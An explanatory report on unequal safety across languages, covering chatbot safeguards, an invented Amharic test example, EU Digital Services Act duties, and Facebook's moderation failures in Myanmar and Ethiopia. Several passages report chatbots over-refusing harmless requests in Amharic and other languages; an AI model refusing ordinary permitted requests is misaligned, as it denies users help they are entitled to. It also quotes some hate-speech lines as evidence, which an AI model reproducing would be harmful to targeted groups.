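# Rules on Equal Safety Across Languages in AI Products

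## What equal safety across languages means

Safety parity means that a product protects its users from harm to a comparable degree in every language it supports. People began to debate publicly whether companies owe users this protection because of social networks, especially after Facebook failed to curb incitement to violence in Myanmar. The question now applies to chatbots too, since products such as ChatGPT and Claude answer in dozens of languages from the day they are released.

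Companies tend to build their safeguards in English first. A safeguard is anything that limits harm from a product, such as a chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests, a filter, a human reviewer, a form for reporting abuse, or a message with the number of a crisis line. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, found that chatbots, moderation systems and search engines all worked far better in English than in other languages. Fluency in those languages has since improved faster than safety work in them. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in more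 than one language.

### How safeguards work, and where language weakens them

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its languages. Developers then train it further on harmful requests paired with good responses, so that it declines to help build a bomb and answers with care when someone mentions suicide. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists further safeguards that are fairly typical. The company writes a usage policy, tests each new model against it before release, and runs classifiers while people use the product. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories such as "hate speech" or "allowed"; Anthropic's are versions of Claude that run alongside the conversation. If one of them detects an attempt to write malware, the system can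 add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a few cases, stop the answer. Human reviewers supplement the classifiers, and the company can warn or ban an account. Users can also report safety problems by email, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*.

All of this needs material in the user's language. Pretraining text comes in many languages, but safety training data is mostly in English. Mustafa and Wu describe the result as broad multilingual ability with largely English safety calibration. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. Some English safety training carries over to other languages, but developers cannot count on it, especially in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data. The same shortage affects classifiers, which also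 learn from labelled examples.

A safety dataset that nominally covers many languages can still lack examples of particular harms in some of them. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined such datasets one language at a time and found no native-language examples on self-harm or sexual content in either group of African languages they studied. A chatbot may still respond well when a speaker of one of those languages hints at suicide, but it has not been trained on such messages.

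Gaps in testing are in one respect worse, because a company that never tests in a language does not learn that its safeguards fail there. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), the technical summary for its chatbot model, lists refusal tests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, none of them a low-resource language. Translating the English tests solves only part of the problem. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) note in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that a health test simply translated from English may omit what Indian users want to know about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. Likewise, in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), harmful requests adapted to local culture exposed failures that plain translations had missed.

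On a social network, users write the harmful material, so safety depends on finding it and deciding what to do about it. Classifiers score the posts, human reviewers look at those with the highest scores, and users report some of what both miss. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, studied this process with 540,000 tweets that were posted on a single day in September 2022 and labelled by trained native speakers. No classifier could tell hate speech from merely offensive posts well enough to work alone, but about half of the hate speech fell within the top 3.2% of scored posts. How many of those posts get reviewed depends on the number of reviewers for each language. In a simulation with the staff numbers reported for Twitter, reviewers prevented a meaningful share of exposure to hate speech in English, French and German,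 while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese stayed "effectively unmoderated". Spanish and Portuguese have plenty of digital text, so scarce data cannot fully explain the gap, which also depends on how companies allocate reviewers across languages.

Staff numbers are hard to interpret on their own, though. In the same simulation, German needed roughly 1,000 moderators for a high level of protection. Arabic needed at least ten times as many, because it had more posts and its classifiers performed worse. YouTube reports 4,187 moderators for English, 22 for Bulgarian and 10 for Estonian in the EU, according to figures collected by INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate. Far fewer people post in Estonian than in English, so ten moderators could in principle be enough, but they also have to cover nights, holidays and every type of harm.

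### Safety, answer quality and translated documents

Comparable protection is a looser requirement than identical treatment. The right crisis line differs between Warsaw and Addis Ababa, and a slur in one language may have no counterpart in another. Which languages a product covers can also be unclear. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) note in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that LinkedIn published figures on its classifiers for 22 languages, while its interface supports 15. People post in languages that a product's interface doesn't offer, and chatbots answer in them, so a rule on parity has to specify whether those languages count.

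Equal safety across languages is different from equal quality of answers. A chatbot can write clumsy Amharic without being dangerous, and it can give instructions for making a poison in fluent Amharic. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, built a test set in ten African languages, including Amharic and Oromo, and found that models often failed to help with harmful requests because their answers were linguistically inadequate, not because they refused. A careless evaluator would count these failures as safe behaviour, but the protection is accidental and would presumably disappear once the model got better at the language. Quality and safety do overlap in some cases, such as when a chatbot harms a user by getting the dose of a medicine wrong.

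A law may require a company to provide its terms of service or instructions in the user's language. This helps people know the rules and complain, but it does not change what the model answers or which posts the classifier catches. Conversely, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to publish moderation figures for each official language of the member states. But under the text that the Council of the EU published, the report need only appear in one of those languages, so a platform can account for its Estonian moderation in a document that many Estonians cannot read.

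### An invented example

Suppose a company tests its chatbot in English and in Amharic, an Ethiopian language with tens of millions of speakers, using 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones in each language. In English, the chatbot answers 10 of the harmful requests harmfully and refuses 30 of the harmless ones. In Amharic, it answers 40 harmfully and refuses 120 harmless ones. A model's unsafe response rate is the share of harmful requests it answers harmfully, and over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests.

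| | English | Amharic | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response rate | 1% | 4% | 3 percentage points | 4 |
| Over-refusal rate | 3% | 12% | 9 percentage points | 4 |

The chatbot's unsafe response rates for harmful requests, 1% in English and 4% in Amharic, differ by three percentage points, which sounds small, and by a factor of four, which sounds large. The difference means 30 more harmful answers in Amharic for every 1,000 harmful requests. The ratio means that a failure is four times as likely in Amharic. If the company cut both rates to a tenth, to 0.1% and 0.4%, the difference would shrink to 0.3 points but the ratio would still be four. The ratio also depends on whether one counts failures or successes. The chatbot handles 99% of harmful requests safely in English and 96% in Amharic, so Amharic's success rate is 97% of the English rate, which looks almost like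 parity. Any rule that sets a permitted ratio therefore has to specify whether it compares failures or successes.

Suppose a regulator sets a minimum standard, a fixed level of safety that every language must reach whether or not the languages are equal, and limits unsafe responses to 5%. English, at 1%, and Amharic, at 4%, would both pass. The company wouldn't have to fix anything, even though a harmful request is four times as likely to get a harmful answer in Amharic. A parity rule alone would let the company close that gap by weakening its English safeguards until the English rate was also 4%, which would make nobody safer. The regulator's 5% limit also applies only to harmful answers. If the same limit applied to over-refusal, English would pass at 3% and Amharic would fail at 12%.

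The chatbot makes more of both kinds of error in Amharic. If it were merely stricter in Amharic, it would refuse more of everything, so it would do worse on harmless requests and better on harmful ones. It does worse on both, which means it is less able to tell the two apart in Amharic. The company could reduce the 4% to 1% by making the chatbot more cautious, but the chatbot would then refuse even more ordinary questions from Amharic speakers. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, call weaker protection combined with a larger loss of helpfulness a "double penalty", and found it in real models for several languages. Part of the loss of helpfulness in their comparison came from thinner, less usable answers rather than refusals, so an over-refusal rate of 12% may understate what Amharic speakers lose.

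Social networks face the same two errors, called under-enforcement (leaving up content that breaks the rules) and over-enforcement (removing content that does not). A platform that reports only one of them can mislead badly. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that if a platform publishes only its rate of wrongly flagged posts, the language its system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A classifier that recognises almost nothing in a language flags almost nothing in it, rightly or wrongly.

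The size of the test matters too. With only 100 harmful requests per language, the same rates would mean one failure in English and four in Amharic, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.3 points either way, more than the difference itself. With 1,000 requests, the margin is about 1.4 points, and the gap is clearly real. When many languages are compared, chance alone produces some gap between the best and the worst even if the system serves them all equally, as Sabadin and colleagues show. Averages, on the other hand, can hide a real gap. If the chatbot's unsafe response rate were 1% in nineteen languages and 4% in Amharic, its average would be only 1.15%. For this reason, Yong and colleagues want developers to publish the result for the worst-served language next to the average.

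### Four kinds of legal duty

Legislators can respond to such a gap in several different ways, the mildest of which is to require companies to disclose figures by language. The company in the example could comply by publishing its four percentages, without narrowing the gap. Article 42 of the DSA imposes such a duty on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must break down their moderation staff by official language, describe the staff's linguistic expertise and report the accuracy of their automated tools in each official language in which they use them. The requirement doesn't cover Amharic, because it is not an official EU language. Disclosure also works only if companies do it properly. Trujillo and colleagues checked the reports of eight large social networks for the second half of 2025 and found that only Facebook and Instagram gave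 classifier figures for all 24 official languages.

A duty to assess risk by language goes further, since the company has to find out whether some users are worse protected and consider why. Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess each year the risks they create, and the assessment "shall take into account specific regional or linguistic aspects". If a similar rule covered Amharic, the company could not leave the language untested, but it could still judge the 4% tolerable and record that judgment.

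Other rules might require a company to provide staff or tools in each language, such as reviewers who read Amharic, a classifier trained on Amharic, or a reporting form in Amharic. An inspector can easily check this by counting people or opening the form. But in the Twitter simulation, the same number of moderators provided very different amounts of protection in German and Arabic, so meeting such a requirement would not guarantee equal safety. The DSA comes close to imposing a duty of this kind. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform has identified and mentions content moderation resources among the possible measures, but it sets no number of staff for any language.

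Finally, a rule can require a given result in each language and let the company decide how to achieve it. The result may be a minimum standard, such as the 5% limit that the invented chatbot already meets. It may also be parity, such as a rule that no language may have more than twice the unsafe response rate of English. The chatbot would break that rule until its Amharic rate fell from 4% to 2%. None of the three DSA articles sets either kind of result. Such a duty comes closest to what users care about but is the hardest to check, because the regulator and the company would first have to agree on a test in Amharic, with requests that Amharic speakers actually make and judges who can read the answers.

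## Facebook in Myanmar, 2013 to 2018

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a largely Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, into Bangladesh. For years before that, people in Myanmar had used Facebook to call the Rohingya dogs and maggots and to urge others to kill them. They wrote mostly in Burmese, the country's main language, which very few of Facebook's reviewers could read.

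### How Facebook became the internet

In 2012 only 1.1% of Myanmar's population used the internet, according to the Reuters investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). The government opened the phone market to foreign companies in 2013, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, and most of these subscribers had bought smartphones.

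Phone companies attracted customers by letting them use Facebook without paying for data. The former head of one of them, Telenor Myanmar, told Reuters that this was entirely Telenor's own initiative. Rohingya refugees who later sued Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, allege that it took a more active part by arranging with phone companies to install the app on new devices before they were sold. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit summarised their complaint in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). The two accounts concern different deals, so both may be true.

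By 2018 Facebook had 18 million active users in Myanmar, a country of some 50 million people. Many of them used no other site, and the government made major announcements on Facebook, including the president's resignation. People who found Facebook unsafe in Burmese therefore could not easily stop using it.

### The number of reviewers who read Burmese

Reuters worked out the number of reviewers from messages that Facebook employees sent in a private group, and from interviews with former reviewers and others who knew the operation. Most of the reviewers worked for Accenture, a contractor, first in Manila and later in Kuala Lumpur.

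| Period | Known reviewers for Burmese | Active users in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No figure; most people who reviewed Burmese posts spoke English | No figure |
| 2014 | 1, in Dublin | No figure |
| Early 2015 | 2 | No figure |
| 2015 | About 4, in Manila and Dublin | 7.3 million |
| 2016 and 2017 | No figure | No figure |
| April 2018 | 3 at Facebook's Dublin office, besides the contractor's staff | No figure |
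| June 2018 | About 60 at the contractor | 18 million |

In 2015, Facebook had four reviewers for 7.3 million users in Myanmar, or one for every 1.8 million. Former reviewers told Reuters that they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, though Facebook said it set no quota. At that pace, four people could review about 4,000 items a day. By June 2018 there was roughly one reviewer for every 300,000 users, six times as many per user as in 2015, but a Facebook official told Reuters that this was "not enough."

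The army's two campaigns against the Rohingya began in October 2016 and August 2017, and the table has no figure for either year. For that period, Reuters reports only that Accenture "slowly" hired more Burmese speakers. Facebook declined to give a worldwide total even in 2018. The record therefore doesn't show how many reviewers could read the posts during the violence.

### What happened to a post in Burmese

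One post that Reuters found, from August 2017, began "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar", using a slur for the Rohingya. Facebook's rules prohibited such posts, but the company could remove one only after a user or a program flagged it and a reviewer understood it.

Users had trouble reporting posts because Facebook let them write in Burmese before it gave them a Burmese interface. The menus and reporting system were in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak. According to Reuters, Facebook introduced a Burmese interface, which volunteers helped translate, around 2015. The Rohingya plaintiffs allege that the reporting tool was available only in English at all relevant times, and no court has tested that allegation. Either way, the problem continued after the violence. In an August 2018 statement that Global Voices quoted, Facebook said that users reported little bad content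 in Burmese, and blamed "challenges with our reporting tools, technical issues with font display" and users' unfamiliarity with its rules. A company that depends on user reports can easily take a low number of them to mean that there is little harmful content.

The font problem also weakened automatic detection. Computers store text as numbers, and the international standard Unicode assigns a number to each character. Many people in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a font that assigns some of the same numbers to different Burmese characters and stores some characters in a different order. For example, one common vowel sign appears to the left of its consonant on the screen, but Unicode stores it after the consonant and Zawgyi stores it before. The same word can therefore look identical to a Unicode user and a Zawgyi user but be stored as different numbers. A classifier trained on Unicode text receives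 scrambled input when someone posts in Zawgyi, and a simple search for a slur may miss it. The Facebook official whom Reuters interviewed did not name Zawgyi, but acknowledged that the company's systems had difficulty with Burmese script because of how computers often rendered the fonts, which made slurs hard to identify.

Sources from 2018 indicate that Facebook's systems processed Burmese poorly and that the company relied heavily on user reports as a result. They do not establish that Facebook had no Burmese classifier at all. The company relied on user reports more than its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first suggested. He said in an interview that Facebook's systems had detected and removed inflammatory messages in September 2017. Six Myanmar organisations that had been reporting dangerous posts themselves replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and Zuckerberg apologised.

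Posts that did reach a reviewer in Manila in the early years usually went to someone who spoke English but no Burmese. One reviewer told Reuters that they would say "I don't know the language" and leave the matter to Facebook. Machine translation would have been little help. Facebook's own tool rendered the post about killing kalars as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The mistranslation shows how poor the company's Burmese software still was in 2018, though it is not direct evidence about hate speech detection, for which Facebook said it used a different system.

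Some failures had little to do with language. Activists reported a photograph of an aid worker in a post that called him "a traitor to the nation", and Facebook replied that the photo broke no rules. It took six weeks of complaints before an employee explained that the activists had reported the photo and not the comment above it. A reviewer fluent in Burmese could have made the same decision under the same procedure. Former reviewers also said they were trained to leave a post up when in doubt.

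People had warned Facebook about the danger in English since 2013, so the language barrier did not keep the company from knowing about it. Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker, met a Facebook vice president in November 2013 to describe the hate speech she had found. In 2014 the researcher Matt Schissler sent the company specific examples, including a Burmese page whose title called for the genocide of all Muslims. The page then came down. David Madden, who had founded a technology centre in Yangon, gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters in 2015 and later told Reuters, "They were warned so many times." Even Myanmar's government had to translate false stories into English before reporting them to the company. This suggests that Facebook could act on a Burmese post once somebody had explained it, but it left much of the explaining to volunteers and hired few people to do it.

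### The investigations of 2018

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission in March 2017 to investigate abuses committed since 2011 in Rakhine and two other states. Myanmar's government refused to let the mission in, so investigators interviewed 875 victims and witnesses and compared their accounts with satellite images, documents and videos. *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the mission also used Facebook posts as evidence. In March 2018 the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, and that in Myanmar "social media is Facebook", Time reported. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) is more careful, calling the role of social media "significant" and Facebook's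 response slow and ineffective. It leaves open how far posts led to violence and calls for an independent investigation of that question.

Reuters and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, School of Law collected more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos that attacked the Rohingya or other Muslims and were visible on Facebook in August 2018. Almost all were in Burmese, and some had been online for as long as six years. Facebook removed the ones that Reuters pointed out and said that "all of it violated our policies". This is strong evidence of under-enforcement, since the company was applying its own rules. But the journalists searched for hateful posts and didn't draw a random sample, so we can't use their collection to estimate what share of such posts Facebook missed, or to determine whether it would have missed fewer in English.

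Facebook also commissioned an assessment from BSR, a consultancy on sustainable business. BSR worked from May to September 2018 and based its method on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding on companies. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Warofka (2018) gave Facebook's account of the result in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*. BSR had concluded that before 2018 the company did not do enough to stop people from using its platform to incite offline violence, and Facebook agreed that it "can and should do more". News outlets had presented the report as a confession, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called it "anodyne" and argued that its findings differed from that portrayal.

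Facebook had already admitted some fault in August 2018, when one of its product managers wrote, "We have been too slow to prevent misinformation and hate". The company promised to hire more Burmese speakers and to invest in AI, as Laursen (2018) reported in *Fortune*, but it told Reuters that it had no immediate plans to hire anyone in Myanmar itself. It removed accounts and pages in August and October and kept their content for investigators. It also began to publish figures for Myanmar, and reported taking action on about 64,000 pieces of content there in the third quarter of 2018 (Facebook, 2018). Without an estimate of how much hate speech stayed up, that figure can't show how well users were protected.

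The changes did not end the problem. Facebook later approved test advertisements containing hate speech in Burmese. Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* covers a recent year of monitoring, in which the group identified 612 ordinary posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok that international law would allow or require states to restrict. Of these, it assessed 232 on Facebook and concluded that such speech "remains persistent" there.

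### How far Facebook contributed to the violence

The evidence that Facebook protected Burmese speakers badly is about as strong as it could be without access to the company's data. Users, reviewers and eventually Facebook itself all described the same failures. English speakers very likely had better protection, but no one published error rates for both languages, so the size of the gap is unknown.

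The effects of the gap are much harder to establish. Mass violence against the Rohingya did not depend on Facebook. In 2012, when about one person in a hundred used the internet, clashes in Rakhine killed scores of people and displaced 140,000, most of them Muslims. In 2017 the main campaign was carried out by soldiers, who act on orders regardless of what they may have read online. The link to Facebook looks more direct in the riots of July 2014 in Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city. A false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread online, and two men died in the fighting that followed. The government briefly blocked Facebook, but the rumour had also spread through other channels.

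The International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled on 19 November 2026, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) describes how the court examined 43 Facebook pages that the army ran or had links to. The page of the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers. Between July and December 2017, the army's network published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech on 36 of the pages. The court treated this campaign as circumstantial evidence that the army intended genocide, and found that, together with discriminatory laws, it "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". But the court rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide. It was not satisfied that the people who wrote them had the specific intent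 to destroy the Rohingya or had directly called for genocide.

This finding concerns the army's use of Facebook. The ICJ decides disputes between states, so it could not rule on the company's conduct, and an atmosphere conducive to violence falls short of a measurable effect. Better Burmese moderation might have removed the army's pages sooner and made its campaign less effective, but the army would still have been there. I would put more weight on the years of threats and degrading abuse that Rohingya and other Muslim users had to see, which moderation could have prevented directly.

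Facebook's ranking of posts is a separate possible cause. As Solomon recounts, Amnesty International argued in a 2022 report that the company's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had ignored repeated warnings. Amnesty called on Meta to pay reparations. Meta replied publicly that it supported efforts to hold Myanmar's military accountable and that local organisations guided its safety work there, but it did not address the argument about algorithms. If Amnesty is right, equal moderation would have solved only part of the problem. The Rohingya plaintiffs describe an algorithm that promoted provocative posts to all users, whatever their language. The two failures would have made each other worse, since an algorithm can only promote the hateful posts that moderators have left up.

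To separate these causes, researchers would need to know who saw which posts, and when, and then compare places where people saw more of them with otherwise similar places where they saw fewer. None of the three investigations made such a comparison. Facebook had this kind of viewing data, but it did not publish even general figures on hate speech in Myanmar until partway through 2018.

### The law and the Rohingya lawsuit

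No law raised in the litigation required Facebook to moderate posts in Burmese. The plaintiffs' expert on Myanmar law pointed to general tort law, which lets people sue over harm, and to two statutes. One covered electronic signatures and data storage, and the other covered using a telecommunications network to threaten or defame someone. The Ninth Circuit found that neither statute addressed a social media company's liability for what its users publish, and the expert knew of no Myanmar case against such a company. The UN Guiding Principles applied in theory but were not binding. The EU's DSA was not adopted until 2022 and protects users in the EU.

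Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Two Rohingya women sued Meta in California on behalf of a larger group and asked for at least $150 billion. They argued that Facebook was a defective product because it rewarded extreme posts, amplified them and did not let users report them in Burmese. A district court dismissed the case because they had sued too late. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason, holding that Section 230 barred all the claims, and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

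The claim about reporting in Burmese comes closest to a claim for safety parity, and it failed partly because of how the plaintiffs' lawyers argued it. In a 2025 case against Twitter, the same court had held that Section 230 does not necessarily protect a company from a claim over its reporting tools. The Rohingya plaintiffs mentioned the English-only reporting tool once in their opening brief and did not defend the argument in their reply, so the judges ruled that they had forfeited it. Another plaintiff could still make the argument, but would have to show that a company has a legal duty to offer a reporting tool in Burmese.

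All three judges also wrote or joined separate opinions arguing that the court's earlier decisions had stretched Section 230 too far. In May the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of 11 judges, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Meta opposed the request, Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. On 3 November 2026, in the sex trafficking case *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), another Ninth Circuit panel cited one of the separate opinions and again held that Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. It gave no sign that the court had withdrawn the April decision. The ICJ has ordered Myanmar to compensate the Rohingya, but the order does not cover Meta. Solomon wrote in December that Meta had still not been held accountable.

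## Ethiopia and the evidence of unequal moderation, 2019 to 2026

War broke out in northern Ethiopia in November 2020, two years after Facebook promised to do better than it had in Myanmar. The federal government and its allies fought the forces of the Tigray region, led by the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), until a truce in November 2022. Ethiopian media carried little news from the conflict areas, so many people looked for it on Facebook, where they also came across incitement. In August 2021, for example, a user writing in Amharic accused the Qimant, a minority in the Amhara region, of supporting the opposition forces. He called them "snitches" and singled out those living in one small town, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Facebook fails to curb the spread of hate speech in Ethiopia* (2021).

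Researchers know more about Facebook's safeguards in Ethiopia than about those in Myanmar, because a former employee disclosed the company's own records.

### Classifiers and reviewers for Ethiopian languages

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data scientist, gave thousands of internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. Her lawyers sent Congress redacted copies, which a group of news organisations obtained. One document showed that in 2020 Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's four most widely spoken languages, according to a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News, *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally*. The company also had no classifier for misinformation in Ethiopia, the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *The tier list*.

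The gap narrowed in 2021. By the end of that year, Meta said publicly that it was automatically detecting hate speech in Amharic, Oromo and more than 40 other languages. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions on individual posts, quoted the statement in *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo*. The Amharic classifier was running by July 2021, when it flagged the post in that case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia* must therefore be wrong about Amharic when it states that Facebook still had no hate speech classifier in Ethiopia in late 2021. The claim probably goes back to the 2020 documents. Meta did not name a classifier for Somali or for Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray.

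Facebook told CNN in 2021 that it had spent two years adding staff and could now review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. KION, an American television station, carried CNN's report. Neither Facebook's statement nor the Board's decision gives the number of reviewers, so neither can be used to calculate a ratio of reviewers to users like the one Reuters worked out for Burmese.

In a May 2019 note quoted by Platformer, Facebook also announced new hurdles for people reporting hate speech and said it would automatically close some reports, such as those about posts that few people had seen. The stated reason was that 75% of hate speech reports concerned posts that broke no rule, and that reviewers could use the time to look for worse posts. That makes sense in a language with a classifier to help reviewers look, but Amharic had none in 2020, so the same policy would have weakened the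 main safeguard for its users.

Some of the failures had causes other than language. A better classifier does not help when a company detects a post and chooses to leave it up. The Continent reported that Facebook staff knew of a large disinformation network aligned with the Fano, an Amhara militia (JURIST, 2021, *African newspaper 'The Continent' reports Facebook failed to contain hate speech*). Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Facebook also preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, because removals could lower a measure of user engagement.

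### How Facebook ranked countries

Facebook kept at least two rankings, which are easy to confuse. It used the first, from the end of 2019, to decide how much protection each country would get around elections.

| Election tier | Countries | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that monitored the network continuously, dashboards, and alerts to election officials |
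| 1 | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, but with fewer resources for enforcing the rules and for alerts outside the election period |
| 2 | 22 others | No war rooms |
| 3 | The rest of the world | Facebook looked at election material only if moderators passed it on |

The second one ranked "at-risk countries" by the danger that online posts would lead to violence. Ethiopia was not in the top two election tiers, but it was in the highest tier for risk. *How Facebook in Ethiopia Became a Place to Fuel Violence*, which summarises CNN's reporting on the documents, says that moderation still could not keep up with the volume of inflammatory posts there.

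Ranking countries leads to unequal safeguards because a country's rank determines when Facebook starts to build them. For its top priorities, the company translated its rules, trained classifiers and employed teams to respond to incitement around the clock. In other countries it might do none of this. According to an internal note, Facebook typically needed a year after making a country a priority to build hate speech classifiers and improve enforcement. The war in Tigray lasted two years, so a classifier begun on the first day would have been ready only halfway through. The note favored reserving classifiers for countries with "on-going violence" and relying on "rapid response tools" where violence was temporary, but nobody can know at the start of a conflict how long it will last. Haugen, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, said Facebook usually added languages "under crisis conditions".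 At the time, people could post in 110 languages, but the company could review posts in only 70.

Facebook also assigned its tiers by country, whereas a classifier works on a language. An Amharic speaker in Washington lived in a tier 0 country, but Facebook had no Amharic classifier in 2020. A high tier also didn't guarantee good tools in all of a country's major languages. India was in election tier 0, yet an undated internal study of an anti-Muslim network there referred to "our lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers".

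Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, defended the ranking to Platformer. She said the tiers followed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should deal with harms according to their scale and severity and whether an effective remedy is possible. Ideally, she said, Facebook would have its rules and classifiers in the language of every country where it operates, but it already had native speakers reviewing posts in more than 70 languages, while the UN has only six official ones. She added that Facebook's systems regularly scanned the world for signs of instability, and that some measures were much quicker to introduce than a classifier.

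Much of this defence is reasonable. If Facebook had spread its reviewers evenly over all languages, it would have had to take some away from countries at war. Ranking by risk can even reduce inequality, if the users in most danger start out with the worst safeguards. The comparison with the UN is weaker, since the UN doesn't host the conversations of people who speak other languages. Ethiopia is an awkward case for the defence as a whole. Facebook had recognised that the risk there was among the highest in the world, so by its own principle it should have given Amharic and Oromo high priority, but in 2020 it still had no hate speech classifier for either. By that December, an effort to place language experts in at-risk countries had succeeded in only six of the ten tier 1 countries and in none of the tier 2 countries. The ranking criteria were not public, so Ethiopians could not argue for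 a higher place.

### The Raya Kobo decision

In late July 2021 an Ethiopian user posted in Amharic that the TPLF had killed and raped women and children in Raya Kobo, a town in the Amhara region, and that Tigrayan civilians had helped. Nearly 5,000 people viewed the post within about a day. One commenter wrote, "Our only option is to stand together for revenge".

Meta's classifier scored the post too low for automatic removal. A reviewer saw it because Meta was sampling Amharic posts with both low and high scores to improve the classifier. That reviewer and a second one, both Amharic speakers, decided that the post was hate speech, and Meta removed it. When the Oversight Board chose to hear the user's appeal, Meta concluded that its reviewers had made a mistake and restored the post. In December 2021, the Board ruled that Meta had to remove the post again under a different rule, which prohibits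 unverifiable rumours that contribute to a risk of imminent violence.

Everyone who judged the post read the Amharic text or a translation by people who knew the language, and they still disagreed. The translations also differed: in the one by Meta's regional team, Tigrayan teachers, health workers and merchants were leading the rebels to their victims, while in the one by an outside company, people in those jobs were the source of the reports. The Board found that both versions accused Tigrayan civilians of taking part in atrocities, so the difference did not affect its decision, but a reviewer with a few seconds per post could easily misjudge such a sentence.

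The main disagreement, which more Amharic-speaking reviewers would not have settled, was about what to do with reports that nobody can check during a war. Meta complied with the ruling but objected that the Board was imposing "a journalistic publishing standard" on ordinary people, in a response it later added to *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Discussing the Situation* (2021). If Meta removed everything unverified, it might silence witnesses to real atrocities. According to Culliford (2022), a Board spokesman replied that Meta's own policies already banned such rumours and that the Board wanted the company to apply them effectively in conflicts.

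The Board did, however, recommend that Meta commission an independent assessment of how people had used Facebook and Instagram to spread hate speech in Ethiopia since June 2020. The assessors would also review Meta's language capabilities there and judge "if they are adequate to protect the rights of its users". Meta was to complete the work within six months and publish it in full. This comes close to asking for a public test of whether Ethiopians had adequate safeguards in their own languages, but the Board did not ask for a comparison with English.

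The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not. In January 2022 Meta promised only to assess whether the recommended study was feasible. It said these studies often take a year or more, and that people in a war zone may be afraid to take part. Both points are fair, but they support a later deadline or a different method. Meta eventually classed the recommendation as work it already does, and the Board noted in *Hotel in Ethiopia* (2024) that the company had published nothing to demonstrate this. Meta had commissioned and published an outside assessment for Myanmar.

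### Test advertisements in Burmese and Amharic

Global Witness, a campaigning organisation based in London, tested Facebook from outside by submitting hate speech as advertisements, which Facebook reviews before they appear. It scheduled the ads for a future date and deleted each one after Facebook had approved or rejected it, so no user saw them.

The first test, in March 2022, used eight real examples of Burmese-language hate speech against the Rohingya, taken from the UN fact-finding mission's work. Facebook approved all eight, as Global Witness reported in *New investigation shows Facebook approves ads containing hate speech inciting genocide* (2022). The company had increased its Burmese reviewers to 99 more than three years earlier, according to The Diplomat's *Facebook Fails to Detect Hate Speech Against Rohingya, Report Claims* (2022).

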